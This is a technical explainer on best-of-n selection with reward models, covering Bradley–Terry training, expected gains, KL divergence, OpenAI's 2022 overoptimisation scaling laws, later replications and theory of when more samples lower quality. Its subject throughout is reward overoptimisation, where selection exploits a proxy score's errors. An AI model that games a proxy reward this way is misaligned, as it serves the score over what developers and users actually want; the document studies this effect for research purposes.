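# Choosing among many sampled answers with a reward model, including overoptimisation and loss of discrimination

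## What happens when a reward model picks one answer from many?

A large language model builds its text piece by piece, choosing each piece at random according to a set of probabilities, so asking it the same question twenty times will usually produce twenty different answers, some better than others. Anyone with enough computing power can generate many answers, judge them all and keep the best. People are too slow and expensive to judge answers at scale, so the job usually goes to a reward model, a second neural network that takes in a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, the answer's score.

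The simplest method, best-of-n, samples n answers to a prompt, scores each one, and returns the answer with the highest score. It requires neither changes to the language model nor access to its internals. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, give the example of a carmaker that runs its in-car assistant on another company's language model and wants to improve the assistant with feedback from its own customers. Generating n answers takes roughly n times as much computation as generating one.

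### How a reward model learns to score

To train a reward model, developers usually start by collecting thousands of comparisons, in which annotators mark the better of two answers to the same prompt. OpenAI used about 16,000 comparisons for an early question-answering system, described in *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), and counted a tie as half a win for each answer.

A formula has to turn these verdicts into scores. The standard choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and whose original use was to rank sports teams from the results of their matches. It makes the chance that one answer beats another depend only on the difference d between their scores:

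probability that the first answer wins = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

If two answers score equally, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, two points to 88% and three points to 95%. During training, the network scores both answers in a pair, and the formula converts the gap into a probability for the annotator's verdict. The penalty is minus the natural logarithm of that probability. It is 0.31 if the annotator's preferred answer scored one point higher than the other, and 1.31 if it scored one point lower. Training adjusts the network to minimise the total penalty over all pairs. The network is typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number instead of text.

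The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding five points to every score changes nothing, and a score of 3 has no meaning on its own. The training data also typically include each answer in only one comparison. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) contrasts this with a public chatbot league in which 130 models met in more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model. The reward model therefore has to learn general features of good answers and apply them to texts that no annotator has compared, including every candidate in best-of-n.

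*Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) notes that in mathematics and programming, where an answer is right or wrong, some reward models' scores can estimate correctness instead of human preference. The selection rule stays the same.

### Proxy score and true quality

The reward model's score is a proxy for the answer's true quality, which is what the developer wants to improve. In a 2022 post on Goodhart's law (the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target), OpenAI gives helpfulness and factual accuracy as examples of true objectives. People have to check these carefully, so a reward model's predictions serve as a substitute that takes less human work. OpenAI also acknowledges in the post that even human preferences can miss what people really care about. Experimenters still need something to measure, so they treat one of three things as true quality: the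 verdict of human judges, agreement with a known correct answer, or the score of a "gold" reward model, which is a second reward model used in place of human judges to make measurement less laborious.

The two quantities diverge in the small example below. The four scores come from a worked example in Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, but the expert's marks are invented for illustration.

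| Answer | Proxy score | Expert's mark out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 5 |
| B | 0.8 | 7 |
| C | 0.6 | 8 |
| D | 0.5 | 4 |

Best-of-4 returns B, with a mark of 7. A random pick from the four would average 6, so selection helped, but it missed C, which the expert liked better.

Best-of-n uses only the order of these scores. B would still have won if the reward model had given the four answers −3, 90, 12 and 0, or if B had led by only a thousandth of a point. Sun and colleagues conclude that a reward model used only to select answers need not be trained to get the Bradley–Terry probabilities right, because any transformation of the scores that keeps their order leaves every choice unchanged.

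Because the choice depends on the order of the scores, one pool of scored answers gives estimates for every n up to the size of the pool, without fresh sampling for each. For example, four answers contain six possible pairs. B has the top score in three of the pairs, C in two and D in one, so the expected mark under best-of-2 is (3 × 7 + 2 × 8 + 1 × 4) / 6, or about 6.8.

The number of samples, n, also determines how high in the range of scores the winner is likely to be. An answer's rank is the fraction of the model's answers to that prompt that score below it. If ties are rare, the rank of a random sample is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The winner's rank is below u only if all n samples rank below u, which happens with probability uⁿ. The chance that the winner is in the top 1% of answers by score is therefore 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 4% for n = 4, 15% for n = 16, 63% for n = 100,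 and nearly 100% for n = 1,000. A developer who samples four answers mostly needs a reward model that can rank ordinary answers. With a thousand samples, the winner almost certainly comes from the upper tail, so the result depends on whether scores still track quality among the highest-scoring answers.

### How much selection gains

Scores have no natural unit, so it helps to measure each one in standard deviations above or below the average for its prompt. If the scores are normally distributed, the winner's expected score in these units is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. No simple formula gives this for every n, but *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* tabulates exact values up to n = 200. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives a close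 approximation, (0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴, for sample sizes up to a hundred million.

The expected maximum grows very slowly. It is 1.03 for n = 4, 1.77 for n = 16, 2.51 for n = 100, 3.24 for n = 1,000 and about 4.9 for n = 1,000,000. For large n it approaches the square root of 2 log n, which keeps growing but at an ever slower rate.

That is the gain in score. The gain in quality depends on how closely score and quality go together. Measure quality in standard deviations too, and suppose that the two are jointly normal with correlation r, where r = 1 means that the scores are perfect and r = 0 that they are worthless. Quality then splits into two parts: r times the score, plus a remainder that has nothing to do with the score. Selection acts on the score alone, so the remainder averages out to zero among winners just as it does among ordinary answers. What is left is

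expected quality of the winner = r × expected maximum of n draws

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, prove a result of this form for a model in which the proxy score equals true quality plus an unrelated component. When that component varies about as much as true quality, r is about 0.7, which is the value used in the table.

| Answers sampled | Winner's expected score | Winner's expected quality | Difference |
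|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.72 | 0.31 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.24 | 0.53 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 1.64 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.76 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.27 | 0.97 |

The first three extra answers raise expected quality by 0.72 standard deviations, enough to exceed roughly three quarters of ordinary samples. Going from 100 answers to 1,000 raises it by only 0.51. A perfect judge would reach a quality of 1.76 with about 16 answers, where this reward model needs 100, and 2.27 with about 53, where this one needs 1,000. When n is large, a modest improvement in the reward model can therefore improve quality more than a great deal of extra sampling.

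The last column shows how far the winner's score overstates its quality. This error is systematic because an answer can come first by being good or by being overrated by the reward model, and the top scorer out of many has usually benefited from both. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls the effect regressional Goodhart and illustrates it with a basketball team chosen on height alone. Tall players do tend to be better, but the team will predictably be less exceptional at basketball than it is in height.

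Standardised units hide part of the overstatement. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) treats the proxy score as true quality plus independent noise, both in the same units. An answer that scores some amount above average then has an expected quality above average of only

Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

times that amount. This fraction is the square of r. With r = 0.7 it is 0.49, so about half of the winner's apparent lead over an average answer is noise. Someone who knows r can shrink the score accordingly and stop being disappointed. Shrinking every score by the same factor leaves their order alone, however, so the same answer wins as before.

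In this model the winner's expected quality rises with every added sample as long as r is above zero, but measured quality can fall at large n. Assuming that scores are normally distributed is harmless, because best-of-n uses only their order, and relabelling any set of scores to follow a bell curve leaves its choices unchanged. The model's weak point is its assumption that expected quality rises linearly with the relabelled score, with the same slope among the top thousandth of answers as among average ones. Training a reward model does not guarantee this.

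### How far selection moves the answers

Researchers use the KL divergence to measure the strength of selection, so that they can compare different sample sizes or compare best-of-n with other ways of improving a model. It measures how far the distribution of selected answers has moved from the distribution of ordinary samples. To calculate it, they take the logarithm of how many times more likely selection has made each selected answer, then average these logarithms over the selected answers. A value of zero means that selection has changed nothing. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

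For best-of-n the calculation is short. Selection makes an answer at rank u likelier by a factor of n × uⁿ⁻¹. With n = 100, answers at the very top become 100 times as likely and answers in the middle practically vanish. The logarithm of the factor is log n + (n − 1) log u, and among winners log u averages −1/n. The result is

KL divergence = log n − (n − 1)/n

which comes to 0.64 nats for n = 4, 3.6 for n = 100 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, showed that the formula is in general an upper bound, nearly exact when the model is unlikely to produce the same answer twice among the n samples. If a model can give only two answers, equally likely, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n becomes.

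Best-of-n is a gentle form of optimisation because its distance from the original model grows only with the logarithm of n. OpenAI reported that on tasks such as summarising text, reinforcement learning (which changes the model itself so that it produces higher-scoring answers) could typically reach about 10 nats before true quality began to drop. Best-of-n would need about 60,000 samples per prompt to move that far. However, the same distance can have different effects under the two methods. The OpenAI post adds that for small movements, best-of-n gains more per nat than reinforcement learning does.

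### Where developers use it

One use of best-of-n sampling is to answer people directly. Lambert notes that the "Pro" tiers of chat services, which spend extra computation on a query, often use it or related techniques.

Selection is also used to produce training data. In rejection sampling, developers generate several answers to each of many prompts, keep those with the highest scores and train the language model further on them, so that it learns to give such answers at the first attempt. Meta did this for its Llama 2 models. A variant keeps the highest-scoring answers across all prompts together. In Lambert's example of five prompts with four answers each, taking the top five overall selects two answers to one prompt and none to another. But if a Bradley–Terry reward model has learned only from comparisons within a prompt, its scores for different prompts needn't be on the same scale,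 so the omitted prompt's answers may have scored low for that reason alone. Selection is used to build training data for reward models too. According to *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026), the most common way to build preference data is to sample several answers from one model and have a person, a reward model or another automated judge pick out preferred and rejected ones.

A third use of best-of-n is evaluation. It serves as a baseline that more elaborate training methods should beat, and it can also test a reward model. Lambert suggests training one copy of a model on answers the reward model selected and another on answers picked at random. If the first copy does no better, the scores or the sampled answers held no useful signal for that task.

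WebGPT is the best-known early case. OpenAI trained GPT-3 to search the web and write paragraph-length answers with references, mostly to questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". Nakano and colleagues then sampled 4, 16 or 64 answers per question and kept the one their reward model scored highest. Human judges preferred the best of 64 to a single answer from the same model 68% of the time. They preferred it to answers by the people who had written the training demonstrations 56% of the time, and to the highest-voted Reddit answer 69% of the time. Reinforcement learning against the same reward model helped less. Judges preferred its answers to the original model's 58% of the time, and combining it with best-of-64 brought little further benefit. One possible reason Nakano and colleagues give is that 64 attempts could visit many more websites than one, and the reward model could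 evaluate what they had found afterwards. They also worked out how best to divide a fixed amount of computation between a larger model and more samples. A moderate number of samples was generally best, ranging from 4 for their smallest model (760 million parameters) to 64 for their largest (175 billion).

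## How does true quality change as the number of samples grows?

The human comparisons in WebGPT stopped at 64 answers per question. To follow quality up to 1,000 or 60,000 answers, people would have to judge the selected answers at many sample sizes, and quality differs only slightly between neighbouring sizes. Telling a 52% preference apart from an even split takes about 2,500 human judgements, which give only one point on the curve.

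Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton at OpenAI avoided this expense in 2022 by using a gold reward model. Their paper, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, is the historical starting point for measurements of overoptimisation. Its language models are small and old, but later researchers reuse its experimental design and compare their results with its formula.

### The 2022 experiment

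The gold reward model had 6 billion parameters and came from OpenAI's InstructGPT project, which trained language models to follow instructions. A language model with 1.2 billion parameters generated pairs of answers to a broad range of prompts, and Gao and colleagues always labelled the answer with the higher gold score as the better one. This gave 100,000 comparisons. They held back 10% for testing and used the other 90,000 to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They left out two smaller proxies that did barely better than chance.

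Best-of-n then picked the answers with the highest proxy scores, and the gold model scored them. To make the results comparable, the researchers shifted all scores so that ordinary answers average zero, and scaled the gold scores to a standard deviation of one. They varied the size of the proxy but kept the language model and the 90,000 comparisons fixed.

The proxy score of the winner kept rising with n. The gold score rose, levelled off and then fell. A short formula fitted the gold scores well. If d is the square root of the KL divergence between selected and ordinary answers, the gain in true quality is

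R(d) = d × (a − b × d)

The coefficient a is the initial gain per unit of distance, and b is the rate at which further selection reduces that gain. Gao and colleagues chose the formula by trying different forms on results up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran best-of-60,000, at about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the result well. They had less success fitting the proxy score, which rises almost linearly with d but curves just enough that a straight line fits poorly.

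The first half of the formula has the same form as the expected maximum of n normal draws, which is close to 1.3 times d for n between 4 and 1,000. If quality rose linearly with the relabelled score, with correlation r, the gain would be about 1.3 × r × d, a straight line in d with no peak. The b term measures how far real reward models fall short of that line.

### Where the peak lies

The slope of the curve is a − 2bd. It is positive at first and reaches zero at

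d = a / (2b)

where the gain is a²/(4b), exactly half of what the straight line a × d would have given. (One caption in the paper labels a/(2b) as the maximum score, but that is the location of the peak and not its height.) At twice this distance, d = a/b, the gain is back to zero, and the winner is no better on average than an answer picked at random.

Suppose a = 1 and b = 0.25. The peak is then at d = 2, where the KL divergence is 4 nats. The KL divergence of best-of-n is nearly log n − 1 for large n, so log n is about 5 and n is about 147. The other rows are calculated the same way.

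| Answers sampled | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.74 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.4 | 0.95 |
| 22,000 | 9.0 | 3.0 | 0.75 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.2 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.0 | 0 |

The curve is symmetrical in d but very lopsided in n, so six answers do about as well as 22,000. Sampling nearly seven times the best number of answers loses only 5% of the gain, so with these coefficients a developer who overshoots mostly wastes computing power. But the best n depends heavily on the reward model. If a/(2b) were 1.5 instead of 2, the best n would be about 25, and if it were 2.5, about 1,400.

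These results are averages over many prompts, and single prompts can look quite different. In one example from the paper, a 12-million-parameter proxy chooses among answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

| Answers sampled | Subject of the winning answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | a sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
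| 100 | a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | a bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | a pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

### What changes the curve

True quality declined less with larger proxies. As the number of parameters grew, b fell and a changed, both smoothly and roughly logarithmically, so Gao and colleagues could predict the height of the peak for each size. They attribute most of the b term to reward models failing on unusual answers, which the next section examines.

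More training data also raised the gold scores and reduced overoptimisation, but a and b did not follow as clear a trend. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size learned almost nothing. Guessing gives an average penalty of 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2), and proxies trained on 2,000 comparisons averaged 0.686 on test data. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times lowered this only to 0.684 and did not improve the gold score of the selected answers. Training on 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655 and gave much better selections.

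Using a stronger language model made little difference to the decline. When a 6-billion-parameter model wrote the answers instead of the 1.2-billion-parameter one, selection improved them less because the unselected answers were already better. But the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. Gao and colleagues tested only these two sizes, so this is weak evidence about much larger models.

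The results of reinforcement learning against the same reward models fit a different formula, R(d) = d × (a − b × log d), with its own values of a and b. Because log d grows more slowly than d, this curve turns down later than the best-of-n curve. Best-of-n gained more per nat at first but deteriorated at a smaller KL divergence. Much of the difference disappeared when the two methods were compared at the same proxy score, although reinforcement learning still reached a somewhat higher peak. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence is a good measure of the amount of optimisation within one method but a

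 poor way to compare methods. Reinforcement learning can move far from the original model in directions that affect neither the proxy score nor the true score.

### Repeats with open models

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the 2022 experiment with publicly available components. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters and was trained on human preferences, and their proxies had between 7 million and 1.3 billion parameters. They sampled up to 12,500 answers per prompt, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 8.4 nats. They stopped there because generating and scoring that many answers for 1,000 prompts took about 700 hours on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor. They reproduced the 2022 results qualitatively. They also ran a version in which a quarter of the training labels were wrong, because human annotators disagree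 about that often.

The decline can start much earlier when the proxy is poor. Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2024) report a small replication in an appendix to *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment*. They used the Pythia family of open language models and AlpacaFarm, a public collection of instructions with human preferences. They trained a gold model with 2.8 billion parameters on all 9,600 comparisons in the training set, and three proxies with 1 billion parameters each on the first 1,000, 2,000 or 4,000 of them.

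| Training comparisons | Average rank correlation with the gold model |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.19 |
| 2,000 | 0.33 |
| 4,000 | 0.36 |

The gold score again rose and then fell as n grew. With limited training data, quality declined beyond 32 answers. AlpacaFarm, which the paper cites, reported a similar decline beyond 16 answers when a quarter of the labels were wrong. In the 2022 formula, a peak at n = 32 corresponds to a d of about 1.6.

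These correlations are weak, and they vary so much (the standard deviations are all above 0.2) that the difference between 2,000 and 4,000 comparisons may mean little. The design also differs from OpenAI's in that the proxies were trained on the same human labels as the gold model, rather than on labels the gold model produced. The gold model was larger and was trained on more of the human labels. The replication confirms the rise and fall at a small scale, but it does not test the exact formula.

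### What the 2026 revision changes

The 2022 paper left the effect of training data without a formula. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. If M is the number of comparisons behind the reward model and K is the KL divergence that selection may spend, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√(min{log M, K})

The d in the earlier formula is the square root of K. While K is smaller than log M, quality is limited by how hard one selects, and the gain rises in proportion to d, as in the 2022 work. Once K exceeds log M, quality is limited by the data, and selecting harder does not improve it further.

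The law comes from a simplified mathematical model. Every possible answer has a true quality drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes a random fraction p of all answers relevant. The developer knows nothing about quality except the results of M pairwise comparisons, made before the prompt arrives. Under these assumptions, no method of selection can gain more than

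σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The data limit arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The comparisons hold no information about any other answer, so a developer can hope for no more than the best of about 2pM normal draws. The expected maximum of that many draws grows as √(2 ln(2pM)).

Aouad and colleagues show that such gains are achievable by comparing every pair in a set of about √(2M) answers, which uses all M comparisons and ranks the whole set. Picking the top relevant answer gives the same square-root-logarithmic growth, and the result is within a factor of √2 of the upper limit when data and KL budget are both large. If the labels are noisy and follow the Bradley–Terry model, ranking answers by their share of wins also works but needs more comparisons to average out the noise.

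They then tested the law with much newer models than OpenAI had used. The gold model was a 70-billion-parameter reward model based on Llama 3.3, and the proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts from a public chatbot comparison site. Pairing the answers to each prompt gave 300,000 comparisons, and the researchers trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of them. They sampled 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, found the n at which the average gold score peaked for each proxy, and plotted the peak score against M.

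For the smallest proxy with noise-free labels, a straight line in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation between ten training-set sizes, compared with 80% for a line in √M and 57% for a line in M. The √log M line also fit well for the larger proxies (98.9% and 97.2%), and when best-of-n was replaced with a softer rule that weights every answer by the exponential of its proxy score. With noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the noise-free ones, the fit was slightly worse, at around 95 to 96%.

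Growth this slow is discouraging for anyone hoping to fix selection by collecting more comparisons. Increasing their number 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises √log M by only 40%. The evidence for the square root is weaker than the evidence for slow growth, because √log M and log M are almost linearly related over this range. For the smallest proxy, a line in log M explained 99.0% of the variation, almost the same as the square root. With noisy labels, the line in log M fit slightly better, at 95.4% to 95.1%. The square root fit better by a statistically significant margin only for the two larger proxies with noise-free labels.

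Aouad and colleagues always used 300 comparisons per prompt and added data by adding prompts, so the smallest training set covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. The improvement may therefore come as much from the variety of prompts as from the number of comparisons. The theory's explanation of the data limit also has no direct counterpart in the experiment. In the theory, selection can gain only from answers that appeared in the training comparisons, but in the experiment every candidate answered a new prompt, so the reward model had to generalise. The fraction p stands in for generalisation, but nobody has measured p.

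The 2022 law's early rise in proportion to d still holds, and there is now a proof that no reward model can do better than √2 × d when true quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of one. (Gold scores for four sample prompts were somewhat skewed, but this did not harm the fits.) The threshold at 2,000 comparisons doesn't seem to apply any more, since the new fit is smooth from 600 upwards, perhaps because the newer proxies start from far better language models. Unlike the 2022 law, the 2026 formula flattens at large K and never turns down, because it describes the best that anyone could achieve with the data, not what happens as someone keeps adding samples. Aouad and colleagues fitted only the height of the peak, not the whole curve, so they neither confirm nor overturn the 2022 law's b term.

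The advice on where to stop is to let K grow in step with log(pM). For best-of-n, K is close to log n − 1, so this means raising n roughly in proportion to the number of relevant comparisons. The construction reaches its limit earlier, at log(p√(2M)), which would mean raising n only in proportion to the square root of the amount of data. Since p is unknown, a developer can't get an actual number from either rule.

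### What a gold reward model can and cannot show

A gold model can score large numbers of answers consistently. The 2026 experiment needed over a million quality scores for its test answers alone. With a gold model, researchers can measure precisely how much worse the selected answers are because the proxy has learned the gold model's preferences imperfectly.

The experiment does not measure the gap between the gold model's preferences and what people want. The post announcing *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* acknowledges this and suggests that most of the difficulty of giving AI systems the right objective may lie in that gap. In the riddle, for example, best-of-10 found the expected answer, a sponge, but the gold model gave the pothole a higher score, so selection had improved the answer by the experiment's standard.

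Errors that the proxy and the gold model share are especially misleading. If both overrate long answers, selection favours length and both scores rise, even though human readers would see no improvement. The measured peak in quality will then be too high and occur at too large a number of samples. Shared errors are likely, as *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, particularly if they are accurate or share a developer or base architecture. OpenAI's gold and proxy models were all versions of GPT-3, and those of Jinnai and colleagues were all Pythia models. The 2026 revision paired a Llama judge with Qwen proxies, which should reduce shared errors but may not eliminate them. Adding more judges doesn't solve the problem either. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that several judges may all respond to the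 same misleading feature, and that their disagreements cannot reveal an error they all make.

Gold models also have quirks that can bias the result the other way. Where the proxy differs from the gold model, it may be closer to human opinion, yet the difference still counts as a proxy error in the experiment. So no fixed correction would turn a gold curve into a human one.

How much overoptimisation an experiment finds can depend on which model judges the selected answers. Jinnai and colleagues tested several pairs of public reward models, using one to select answers and the other to judge them. When the two models came from the same training procedure and had a rank correlation of 0.66, restraining the selection brought little or no benefit. Fairly strong restraint gave the best results with judges whose correlations with the selecting model were only 0.20 and 0.29.

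OpenAI's gold model always preferred the answer with the higher score, which is unrealistic because people disagree with one another. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4 with a single prompt agreed with human annotators 65% of the time, nearly as often as the annotators agreed among themselves (66%). But training on its labels gave qualitatively different results on overoptimisation from training on human labels, because its verdicts varied less than people's do. To reproduce the human pattern, Dubois and colleagues had to simulate 13 different annotators and flip a quarter of the verdicts at random.

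Results that depend on one learned judge can be fragile, as a recent experiment on story writing illustrates. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) trained language models on the verdicts of proxy judges, rather than using best-of-n, and measured progress with a gold model. The gold model was trained on Reddit votes and agreed with them on 79% of unseen pairs of human-written stories. In seven of eight settings, it rated models trained by a judge that gives its verdict without reasoning first above those trained by a reasoning judge. A different, larger model compared 80 pairs of stories from two of these settings and preferred the story from the model trained by the non-reasoning judge 42 times, about the 40 expected by chance. In one of the two settings, 94% of the stories from the version the gold model rated higher began with the same line.

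## Why can choosing from more answers give a worse one?

The jointly normal model of score and quality cannot produce the decline seen in the 2022 experiment, because it assumes that quality keeps rising with the score, even at the highest scores. Without that assumption, the expected quality of the top-scoring answer still has a simple formula, which shows when extra samples lower that quality.

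### Average quality at each rank

The calibration curve Q(u) is the average true quality of the answers at rank u, where u again runs from 0 for the lowest scores to 1 for the highest. For questions with a right answer, Q(u) is the fraction of answers at that rank that are correct.

As in the calculation of the KL divergence, selection multiplies the probability of an answer at rank u by n × uⁿ⁻¹, because any of the n samples could be the winner and the other n − 1 must all rank below it. Averaging Q with these weights gives the expected true quality of the chosen answer:

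V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) n uⁿ⁻¹ du

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula, and *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) builds a general theory on it. The formula is exact if the samples are independent and no two scores tie. The language model and the reward model affect the result only through Q, and the number of samples affects it only through the weights. When n = 1, the weights are all 1, so V(1) is the average quality of an ordinary answer. Using the average Q over a set of prompts in the formula gives the average V over those prompts.

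As n grows, the weights concentrate near u = 1. The winner comes from the top 1/n of answers about 63% of the time and from the top 3/n about 95% of the time. With 64 samples, half of the winners come from the top 1.1%. The result of best-of-n therefore depends mainly on roughly the top 1/n of the calibration curve, and the rest matters less as n grows.

A fault that affects only a reward model's highest-ranked answers can stay hidden until n is large. Gui and colleagues prove that if two reward models have calibration curves that differ only in the top fraction δ of ranks, their values of V(n) differ by at most 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ times the full range of quality. A fault in the top one in 10,000 answers can therefore change the result of best-of-100 by at most 1% of that range, but it can change the result of best-of-10,000 by up to 63%. Even if V(n) is still rising at the largest n tested, it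 may fall at larger n.

### A worked example

Suppose Q(u) = 0.3 + 0.5u up to u = 0.98, and Q(u) = 0.2 above that. The reward model ranks the bottom 98% of answers sensibly, with quality rising from 0.3 to 0.79, but the top 2% are mostly bad answers that it greatly overrates.

| Answers sampled | Chance that the winner is in the top 2% | Expected quality V(n) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.54 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.65 |
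| 8 | 15% | 0.66 |
| 32 | 48% | 0.50 |
| 128 | 92% | 0.24 |

V(n) is highest at n = 6, where it is 0.66. From 27 samples onwards, the chosen answer is worse on average than one picked at random, and V(n) eventually falls to 0.2.

The decline starts surprisingly early. One might expect trouble at around 50 samples, when the pool contains one overrated answer on average, but quality peaks when the winner is in the bad region only 11% of the time. A second formula from Gui and colleagues explains why:

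V(n + 1) − V(n) = ∫₀¹ uⁿ (1 − u) dQ(u)

A new sample changes the result only if it beats the current winner, and the change is the rise or fall in Q between their ranks. The factor uⁿ(1 − u) is the chance that the current winner ranks below u and the new sample ranks above u. In the example, the seventh sample gains an average of 0.009 from the upward-sloping part of the curve and loses an average of 0.010 from the drop at u = 0.98. The chance of crossing the drop is small, but the drop is deep enough (0.59) that the average loss exceeds the gain.

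The fault would only slightly lower the reward model's score on a general test. If Q(u) is the chance that an answer is correct, a random correct answer outscores a random incorrect one 64% of the time. This would have been 67% if the line had continued upwards to u = 1.

### Quality falls only if the calibration curve does

Gui and colleagues prove that V can fall only if Q does, so if Q never falls, more samples never hurt on average, however weak the reward model is. More generally, V has no more turning points than Q. The proof is a version of Descartes' rule of signs, which limits how many positive roots a polynomial can have by counting sign changes among its coefficients.

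As n grows, V(n) can switch between rising and falling fewer times than the calibration curve Q does, but never more. A dip in the middle of Q may not produce a dip in V, because best-of-n spreads its weight over many ranks when n is small and puts most of it above the dip when n is large. If Q falls at the top ranks, V eventually falls too, because V(n) approaches Q's value at the top. If Q rises to a single peak and then falls, V does the same, so once an extra sample fails to help, no later one will.

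The same rule holds for a finite pool of scored answers. Every turn in the measured best-of-n curve has a matching turn in average quality by rank. The turn in average quality may be due to chance, so a measured decline still needs a significance test.

### Errors that are independent of quality

Whether Q falls near the top depends on the kind of errors the reward model makes. The simplest assumption is that score = quality + error, where the error is independent of quality. Gui and colleagues also assume that quality has an upper and a lower limit. Three outcomes are then possible, depending on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

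Suppose half of all answers are correct, with quality 1, and half are incorrect, with quality 0. An answer that scores 10 is either correct with an error of 9 or incorrect with an error of 10. The chance that it is correct depends on how much more common an error of 9 is than an error of 10. The table gives this chance for three error distributions in their standard forms. The Laplace distribution is a two-sided exponential, and Student's t with 3 degrees of freedom is a common heavy-tailed distribution.

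| Score | Normal error | Laplace error | Student's t error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 68% |
| 10 | nearly 100% | 73% | 60% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 73% | 51% |

When errors are normally distributed, each additional unit of error is rarer than the one before by a growing factor. A higher score is therefore stronger evidence of quality, and V(n) keeps rising towards the maximum, though slowly. When answers are either right or wrong, the share of wrong choices shrinks more slowly than any negative power of n.

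With Laplace errors, each additional unit of error is rarer by the same factor, so beyond a certain point a higher score gives no more information. V(n) therefore rises and then levels off, at 73% in the example.

With heavy-tailed errors, the factor approaches 1. An error of 100 is almost as common as one of 99, so an extreme score gives almost no information about the answer, and V(n) returns to the average of ordinary answers. Gui and colleagues calculated that, for this two-valued example with t-distributed errors, the best n is 5 with 1 degree of freedom, 11 with 3, and between 22 and 24 with 5. Fewer degrees of freedom mean heavier tails. Making the errors three times as large barely changed these numbers.

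The return to average can take very many samples if the tails are only slightly heavy. With ν degrees of freedom, the remaining gain shrinks roughly as n^(−1/ν). At n = 512, this factor is 0.08 for ν = 2.5 but 0.81 for ν = 30. Mixing even a small share of heavy-tailed errors with normal ones eventually causes the return, though it happens later when the share is smaller.

If a reward model's errors are independent of answer quality, picking the highest-scoring answer is never worse on average than picking at random, even when the errors are heavy-tailed. Raising an answer's quality while leaving its error unchanged can only raise its score, so a better answer is always at least as likely to be chosen as a worse one. If a reward model's choices are worse on average than random ones, its errors must depend on quality, as they do in the worked example, where best-of-32 falls below the average.

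### When bad answers have the largest errors

In the fourth case of Gui and colleagues' analysis, the errors are not independent of quality. They are normal and average zero at every level of quality, but their standard deviation varies with quality. As n grows, the winner's expected quality approaches the level at which errors vary most. If that level is below average, selection eventually does worse than random choice, even though the reward model is unbiased and its errors are not heavy-tailed. For example, suppose quality ranges from −2 to 1 and the standard deviation of the error is proportional to the absolute value of quality. Errors then vary most for the worst answers, and V(n) falls towards −2.

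The reason lies in how fast a normal distribution falls away. The density of scores near an extreme value s, among answers with quality r and error standard deviation σ, is roughly proportional to

exp(−s²/(2σ²) + s r/σ²)

Quality affects only the second term, which grows in proportion to s. The first term depends on σ and grows with s², so a larger σ outweighs any advantage in quality once s is large enough.

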